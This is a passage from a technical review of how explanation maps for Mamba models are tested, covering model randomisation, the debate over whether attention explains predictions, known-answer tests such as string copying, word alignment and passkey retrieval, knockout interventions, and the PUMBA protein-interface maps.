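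If a map had a gap of 40 and the position-only ranking had a gap of 25, only 15 points would reflect the individual image. Another option is to score each image with the map of another, randomly chosen image. This keeps the smoothness and typical layout of real maps and removes only the connection to the image's content.

The published results include few of these controls:

| Results | Random | Position-only | Centre-only |
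|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet masking, Ali and Wolf and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Object outlines, Ali and Wolf and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Film reviews, Ali and Wolf and colleagues | yes, as curves | no | not applicable |
| Science questions, Wolf and colleagues | no | no | not applicable |
| Benchmark, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | yes | no | no for images |

The random row in the Berlin benchmark shows little about the effect of the mask itself, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report only the gap, which is close to zero for a random order however harsh the mask is. The area under the random curve would show how fast the model fails when the ranking contains no information.

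Hooker and colleagues added another control that would suit Mamba, a filter that marks edges in the image. Its output closely follows the content of each image but doesn't depend on the model. If an explanation map scores no better than the filter, it may be highlighting contrast.

### Randomising the model

A map is supposed to explain a trained model, so it should change when the training is undone. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the new maps with the originals. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method with crisp results, hardly changed when the upper layers were random, so they mostly reflected the image. In a second version of the test, they trained the network on shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed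 from those of a properly trained one.

The check needs no masking, so it avoids the problems with fillings. It also doesn't need many images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, which describes a variant that adds random noise to the layers, used 1,000 images for its masking scores but 100 for randomisation because of the computing time.

For Mamba, raw attention and rollout don't use the classifier at the end of the network, so randomising it leaves both maps unchanged and they necessarily fail the first stage. Mamba-Attribution uses gradients that pass through the classifier, so its map should change.

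The later stages are harder to interpret. Mamba's retained fractions lie between 0 and 1 for any parameters, so the influence of distant tokens decays even in a random network, which may give more weight to patches near the CLS token. This decay would account for part of any similarity between the trained and randomised maps. Subtracting each network's average map before comparing would remove most of this effect. The released code for rollout and Mamba-Attribution also uses only the last 9 of 24 layers, so randomising the first 15 affects the maps only by changing the later layers' inputs.

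The 2024 papers from the two groups don't report this check. It is worth running first because a failure is hard to explain away, but passing it proves little. A program that used the parameters only to seed random noise would pass, because it would produce a different map for every network.

### The dispute about attention

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions years before anyone derived an attention matrix from Mamba. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text models that put an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little, and Jain and Wallace could usually find a very different set of weights that gave almost the same output. They argued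 that if two contradictory sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can be considered the reason for it.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the alternative weights came from changing one component for one input at a time, while a real model learns its attention together with its other components. They therefore trained complete models to keep the original predictions but use different attention. This was possible, but the new attention weights were less useful than the originals when transferred to a simpler network. On some datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, so there was little for the learned weights to explain. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the model, the task and what one means by an explanation.

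Both sides of the Mamba literature cite this dispute without settling it for their own models. Ali et al. and Wolf et al. quote Jain and Wallace's title, then point out that explanations of transformers rely on attention anyway. That practice is not evidence of faithfulness. Rezaei Jafari et al. cite both Jain and Wallace's paper and Wiegreffe and Pinter's as reasons to distrust attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter partly defend it.

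The shuffling experiment doesn't carry over well to Mamba. An attention layer is a separate component, and its weights for one word can take any values that sum to one. Mamba's implicit matrix is the recurrence written in another form, so its rows are tied together. In the three-token example from the construction of the matrix, the second row began with 0.5 and 2, and the third with 0.4 and 1.6, each 0.8 times the value above it. When the memory is a single number, earlier tokens must keep the same proportions in every later row, so swapping the 0.4 and the 1.6 would describe a computation the recurrence can't perform. A real channel has several memory coordinates, which loosens the constraint but doesn't remove it in long sequences. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to tampering is therefore even stronger for Mamba.

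Three other tests from the dispute do carry over. The first is to correlate the weights with the effect of replacing single tokens, which would also reveal hidden forgetting. The second is to train several copies of a classifier from different random starts and check whether copies that make similar predictions also produce similar maps. The third is to train a version of Mamba whose recurrence weights don't depend on the input, like the equal-weights baseline for attention. If this version classified film reviews as well as standard Mamba, the input-dependent pattern in the matrices would matter little for that task.

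The matrix still needs these tests even though it is exact. The attention weights in Jain and Wallace's models also gave the layer's output exactly when multiplied by its inputs. The difficulty was that those inputs already mixed information from several words, and the token representations in the later layers of a Mamba model also mix information in this way.

### A checklist

For someone running or reviewing a masking test on Mamba or RWKV:

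- State the filling, the step size, the quantity recorded and how the area is computed, and repeat the test with a second filling.
- Mask in both orders, and publish the two areas as well as the gap.
- Include the curve for a random order, with random masks as coarse as those of the map.
- Score a position-only ranking, and for images a centre-only ranking.
- If one map is smoother than another, blur the rougher one and score it again.
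- Replace tokens one at a time and look for large effects from tokens with small weights. Inspect any step where masking a relevant token raises the class score.
- For a sample of inputs, repeat the masking with the original recurrence weights copied in.
- Randomise the classifier and then the layers, and check that the maps change.
- Choose settings on different data from the data used for the final scores, and say whether the method performs the same operation as the test.
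- Repeat the comparison on several trained copies of the model and report the spread.

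## Testing maps where the relevant tokens are known

A tester can avoid the side effects of masking by choosing a task in which only certain tokens contain the answer. If a model correctly repeats a random string, it must have used the matching letter in the original to produce each letter, because nothing else in the input reveals it. The tester leaves the input unchanged, draws the map and checks whether it highlights the right letters.

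Comparing a map with object outlines also requires no masking, but a classifier may rely on the background instead of the object. When the model has to retrieve a random string from its input, it must use the tokens that contain the string. Most tasks fall between these two cases. The tokens treated as relevant are the ones a person would use, so they test the map fairly only if the model solved the task in the same way.

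Mamba may not always use every token on the tester's list. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that Mamba does well when the key information is in one place but struggles when it is spread out. A model that relies on local patterns can answer correctly without using all the listed tokens.

### How LaTIM splits the computation

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, introduced a method for explaining Mamba-1, the original version, and Mamba-2, and tried it on three tasks with known answers. LaTIM calculates what each token contributes to a layer's output at each position. Implicit attention averages the weights over channels, but LaTIM keeps the channels separate until the end. For Mamba-1, the contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ is, in slightly simplified notation,

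$$T_i(x_j) = W_o^\top \Big( z_i \odot \sum_{s=0}^{3} \big(\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j+s} + \delta_{i,j+s} D\big) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(w_s \odot u_j) \Big)$$

Here $u_j$ is token $j$ after the block's first linear layer. The convolution passes it to its own position and the next three, with filter coefficients $w_s$. Each piece goes through the activation separately, then reaches position $i$ with the S6-only weight $\tilde{\alpha}$. The $D$ term is the direct path that the published attention matrices omit. The symbol $\delta$ is 1 when its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. The gate $z_i$ and the last linear layer $W_o$ then apply to the sum.

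Unlike the full-layer matrix, LaTIM includes $W_o$ and multiplies the weights by the input values. In the three-token example, it would therefore use the products 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, as MambaLRP does, rather than the weights alone.

LaTIM's token contributions don't add up exactly to the layer's output, because the SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. If two neighbouring tokens each add 1 to the convolution's result, the activation returns 1.76 for the total of 2, but LaTIM assigns 0.73 to each token, which adds up to 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso propose removing the activation and retraining the model to eliminate this error.

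An exact split is still possible without retraining. The full-layer matrix and MambaLRP both hold the sigmoid inside SiLU constant, which would give each token 0.88 and the correct total of 1.76. Pitorro and Treviso do the same with Mamba-2's normalisation layer, which they treat as fixed once its input is known.

A contribution is still a long list of numbers, and they reduce it to one score in three ways:

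- **LaTIM (ℓ2)** takes the length of the vector.
- **LaTIM (ALTI)** subtracts the contribution from the layer's output and measures how much smaller the output becomes, or zero if it becomes larger.
- **LaTIM (ALTI-Logit)** measures how much the contribution raises the logit of the word that the model produces, and combines all layers.

The choice of measure can determine whether a token appears on the map. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 2) and (0, −2), so the output is (3, 0). Measuring contributions by length gives the tokens scores of 3.6 and 2. ALTI instead subtracts each contribution from the output. Subtracting the second leaves (3, 2), which is larger than the output, so ALTI gives the second token zero even though it cancelled part of the first token's contribution.

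### Copying a random string

For the copying task, Pitorro and Treviso trained 13-million-parameter versions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. With 32 possible tokens, a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The map has a row for each copied token and a column for each original token, so a correct map should have a bright diagonal.

They count the main diagonal and the two diagonals next to it as correct. Some shift is expected, because at the first copied token the model is already predicting the second. But they chose this criterion after seeing that the models' patterns lay slightly off the main diagonal. They also chose the layers by inspection, using the fourth for Mamba-1 and the third for Mamba-2 because copying appeared there. Basing the criterion partly on the maps makes the test weaker than if it had been fixed beforehand, although a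 map still needs high scores near the diagonal to do well.

Unlike the AUC for masking, the AUC here is the probability that a correct entry scores higher than an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. Average precision is calculated as it is for object outlines, and recall at K is the share of all correct entries that are among the K highest-scoring entries. If the test covers only the 50 by 50 grid, 148 of its 2,500 entries are correct, so a random map would have an average precision of about 0.06.

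| Method | Model | AUC | Average precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention, S6-only | Mamba-1 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Mamba-1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| MambaLRP | Mamba-1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| LaTIM (ℓ2) | Mamba-1 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | Mamba-1 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | Mamba-1 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Implicit attention, S6-only | Mamba-2 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
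| Mamba-Attribution | Mamba-2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| LaTIM (ℓ2) | Mamba-2 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | Mamba-2 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | Mamba-2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

All versions of LaTIM beat the other methods on every measure. The lead is large on Mamba-2 but modest on Mamba-1, where the best LaTIM map finds only 36% of the correct entries.

The order of the other methods contradicts the masking benchmark. MambaLRP came first there in every combination of model and dataset, but here it is last on two of the three measures, and its AUC is worse than chance. Its average precision is well above chance, however, so some correct entries must rank near the top and many others near the bottom. This would happen if many of the correct tokens had strongly negative scores and the test ranked signed scores rather than absolute values. Pitorro and Treviso don't explain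 how they treated the signs. Repeating the test with absolute values would show whether MambaLRP misses the copied tokens or gives them large scores with the wrong sign.

The comparison also omits the full-layer matrix, which includes the convolution and the gate, as LaTIM does. These may account for part of LaTIM's lead, so the scores don't show how much the new decomposition adds to existing implicit attention methods.

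### Aligning words in translation

For translation, the known answer is an alignment that links each word to its counterpart in the other language. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 and 370 million parameters on translated talks and compared the maps with such links. Their measure is the alignment error rate. When there is only one kind of link, it equals

$$1 - \frac{2 \times \text{links in both}}{\text{links from the map} + \text{links in the reference}}$$

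If a map gives 10 links, the reference has 12, and 8 are in both, the error rate is $1 - 16/22 = 0.27$. Lower is better. The table shows the results for the larger models, with Mamba-2 in the last column.

| Method | Layers | German, gold links | German, automatic links | French, automatic links | Mamba-2: German, gold links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | all | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 | – |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | all | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
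| Implicit attention, S6-only | best | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mamba-Attribution | best | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LaTIM (ℓ2) | best | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | best | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In this test, MambaLRP beats Mamba-Attribution in all six comparisons on Mamba-1, including those with the smaller model. This ranking matches the masking benchmark, while the other known-answer test gives the opposite ranking with the same methods and the same kind of model.

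The gold column is the most informative because its links come from an established reference set that David Vilar and colleagues published in 2006. Another neural network, AwesomeAlign, produced the links for the other two sets, so a map can lose points where AwesomeAlign is wrong.

On the gold links, LaTIM (ℓ2) has an error rate only 0.03 lower than MambaLRP's, and it had the advantage of using its best layer. A Mamba model of this size has 48 layers, and choosing the best map after scoring them all would lower the error rate even if the layers differed only by chance. Pitorro and Treviso don't describe how they chose the layer. The S6-only maps also used their best layer and still had an error rate of 0.85, so layer selection can't explain LaTIM's lead over them.

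The approximation in LaTIM seems to have little effect on the error rate in this task. Pitorro and Treviso removed the activation from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 and trained it further, which made the contributions match the layer's output exactly. Its German error rate was 0.46, the same as that of a model that kept the activation and had the same extra training. Translation quality was almost unchanged.

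A word alignment is a less certain ground truth for translation than the diagonal is for copying. One of the German test sentences begins "Es wäre gut", and its English version begins "It would be helpful". Once the model has written "It would", English grammar alone makes "be" likely. A faithful map for "be" might therefore highlight "would" and almost nothing in the German sentence, which the test would count as an error. This affects all the methods, but not necessarily equally, since a method that spreads relevance over the English words loses more points than one that puts more of it on the German words.

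### Finding a number in a long text

In a retrieval task, the model must find a fact in mostly irrelevant text. Pitorro and Treviso used passages that assign "magic numbers" to invented names and asked Mamba-2 models for one of them. In one example, the 370-million-parameter model gives the number for "determined-consignment" when asked about "itchy-obligation". The LaTIM map highlights both numbers, while the S6-only map also highlights words such as "determined" and "mentioned", which Pitorro and Treviso call misleading.

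They don't score these maps, and the example is hard to judge because the model's answer is wrong. The model gave the number for a name that includes "Determined", so that word may well have influenced the mistake. If it did, a faithful map should highlight it.

The models' accuracy is better evidence. When the text contains two numbers, the 370-million-parameter model is right 65.4% of the time if the correct number comes first and 47.3% if it comes second. With four numbers, it is right 53.6% of the time if the correct number comes first and 26.7% if it comes later. Pitorro and Treviso describe these as declines of 38% and 101%, but the declines are 28% and 50%. Their figures are how much higher accuracy is for the first number. The three other model sizes also favour the first number. Pitorro and Treviso report that LaTIM's maps consistently put more weight on it too, so the maps agree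 with a bias that can be measured without them.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP on a simpler version of the task. They hid a passkey among repeated sentences about grass, sky and mountains, and had the model complete the phrase "The passkey is". The model was a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and placed the passkey at eleven depths.

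The MambaLRP paper counts a map as correct if the passkey is among the two tokens the map ranks as most relevant. It allows two because the top token is usually the one just before the word being generated, and the evidence usually comes second. The paper calls the share of correct maps explanation-based retrieval accuracy, and concludes from its results that MambaLRP accurately identifies the information the model uses.

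Two random tokens out of 2,048 would almost never include the passkey, so high accuracy rules out a map that is mostly noise, but not one that highlights unusual tokens. The surrounding sentences contain no digits, so a program that marked every number would get a perfect score without running the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran no other explanation method on this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether MambaLRP does better than implicit attention.

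### The right number from the wrong sentence

In one of their examples, the text begins with "Pass the key to room 6300" and gives the passkey, also 6300, much later. The tokenizer splits the number into "6" and "300". After writing "6", the model correctly continues with "300", but MambaLRP's map highlights the "300" in the sentence about the room.

This example would pass a test of the model's answers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude from the map that the model got the right number from the wrong sentence. If so, the example supports their method, because a map that only reproduced what people expect would have highlighted the sentence about the passkey. Their explanation is also plausible, since the text mentions the room first and Pitorro and Treviso found that Mamba-2 prefers the first number.

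The researchers count it as evidence that the map is accurate when it highlights the passkey, but when it highlights something else, they still assume the map is accurate and conclude that the model made a mistake. An inaccurate map could also have highlighted the room in this example. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the map is wrong or the model solved the task in an unintended way. That requires independent evidence of which sentence the model used.

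Changing the room number to 6400 and leaving the passkey as it is could provide that evidence. If the model then continued "6" with "400", it would have used the sentence about the room. If it still wrote "300", it would probably have used the passkey sentence, at least in the changed text. Both versions are ordinary English without black squares or placeholders, so the result would be easier to interpret than a masking score. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report such a test.

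Known-answer tests could check each example by changing the number at the known location, then score the maps only on cases where the model's answer changes with it. This would remove most of the cases where the model used something else, though a model may combine several sources.

### Blocking one connection at a time

Intervening inside a model can also show which tokens it used. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero and measured how this changed the probability of the correct answer. They adapted the technique from transformer research that blocks attention from one token to another.

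The prompts are unfinished factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". The subject, "Beats Music", is known to matter because the rest of the prompt could be about any company. The experiment used 672 facts that every model in the comparison completed correctly, and blocked connections to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time. Blocking fewer layers at a time had less effect, probably because the same information arrives through several layers.

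Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer in every Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and transformer model, most clearly in the layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2, an older transformer, depended on the relation (the part of the prompt that asks about ownership) in its early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it in later ones. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) had earlier found similarities with transformers too, but they blocked a token from all later tokens at once, so their experiment can't isolate that token's direct connection to the last token.

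Knockout removes a token's contribution but keeps its effect on forgetting, which neither masking nor any other change to the text can do. In the three-token example, setting the second token's weight to zero lowers the output from 4.8 to 3.2, while deleting the token lowered it to 4.4.

Within a layer, the result follows from the matrix by definition, so it doesn't test the matrix. The effect on later layers does test it, because those layers may ignore the information that a large weight carries. Endy and colleagues' results show that at least some of the subject's entries carry information that the prediction needs.

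Like the maps, however, knockout misses the influence a token has by making the model forget earlier tokens, which only a change to the input reveals. In the earlier example of hidden forgetting, setting the second token's weight to zero lowers the output only from 1.1 to 1.0, whereas replacing the token with a neutral one raises it to 5.

| | Masking an input | Zeroing matrix entries |
|---|---|---|
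| What it removes | the token, everywhere in the model | chosen connections in chosen layers |
| Effect on forgetting | changes with the token | unchanged in the layer concerned |
| Other routes for the information | closed | open |
| What it can test | whether the map ranks the inputs correctly | whether the weights carry information the model needs |

Some information also gets past the block, because the convolution has already mixed each token with up to three earlier ones. If every word in the example is one token, "by" already contains information from "Music", and blocking the column for "Music" doesn't remove it. Endy and colleagues note that their method can't explain the role of the convolution or the gate.

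When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. In a map based on weights alone, a large entry there would count as support for the answer, but removing the connection made the answer more likely. They don't explain this result. The intervention puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the result could be an artefact, as can also happen with masking.

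They also blocked channels selectively. Zeroing the slowest-decaying third of the channels had nearly the same effect as zeroing all of them, while zeroing the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This is roughly what we would expect, since a channel that retains 10% of its memory per token has almost nothing left of a subject five tokens back. The result may still be useful for building maps, because averages over all channels include many that can't carry information from distant tokens.

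These experiments do not evaluate an explanation map, because Endy and colleagues chose the connections by their role in the sentence, not by their weight. The same code could test a map by zeroing the entries with the largest weights first, then repeating the run with the smallest first and in random order. If zeroing the largest entries had no more effect than zeroing random ones, there would be little reason to consider a map based on their size faithful.

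### Maps of protein interfaces

Researchers who use Mamba in other fields sometimes know a lot about which parts of the input should matter. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) built a model that judges whether a proposed fit between two proteins is realistic. PUMBA receives images of the two protein surfaces where they meet, with separate channels for properties such as charge, shape and hydropathy, which is how strongly the surface attracts or repels water. It replaces the transformer in an earlier model, PIsToN, with Vision Mamba, and Shirali and Narasimhan derive its maps from implicit attention.

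Shirali and Narasimhan evaluated PUMBA's predictions on eight datasets but its maps on one example, a pair of identical proteins (database code 1J3R). PUMBA and PIsToN both put the most weight on hydropathy. The parts PUMBA highlighted for this property were mostly hydrophobic (water-repelling), and Shirali and Narasimhan take this to confirm that the model's attention is correct.

This is weak evidence because water-repelling patches are common where proteins bind. A random selection from the same surface might also be mostly hydrophobic, and the paper doesn't report the hydrophobic share for the whole interface. A map that followed the bright areas of the hydropathy image could give the same result. Agreement with PIsToN shows only that the two models' maps are similar. The paper also gives the cutoff for important pixels as a z-score of at least −1.96, which would include about 97.5% of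 normally distributed scores. The intended cutoff was probably +1.96, which would include about 2.5%.

Biologists can measure how much an amino acid matters for a protein's binding by replacing it and testing how strongly the altered protein binds. Where such measurements exist, one could check whether PUMBA's maps rank the important amino acids above the others in the same interface. But a good match would show only that the maps agree with the measurements. To learn whether PUMBA relies on those amino acids, one would also have to change them in its input and see whether its score changes.
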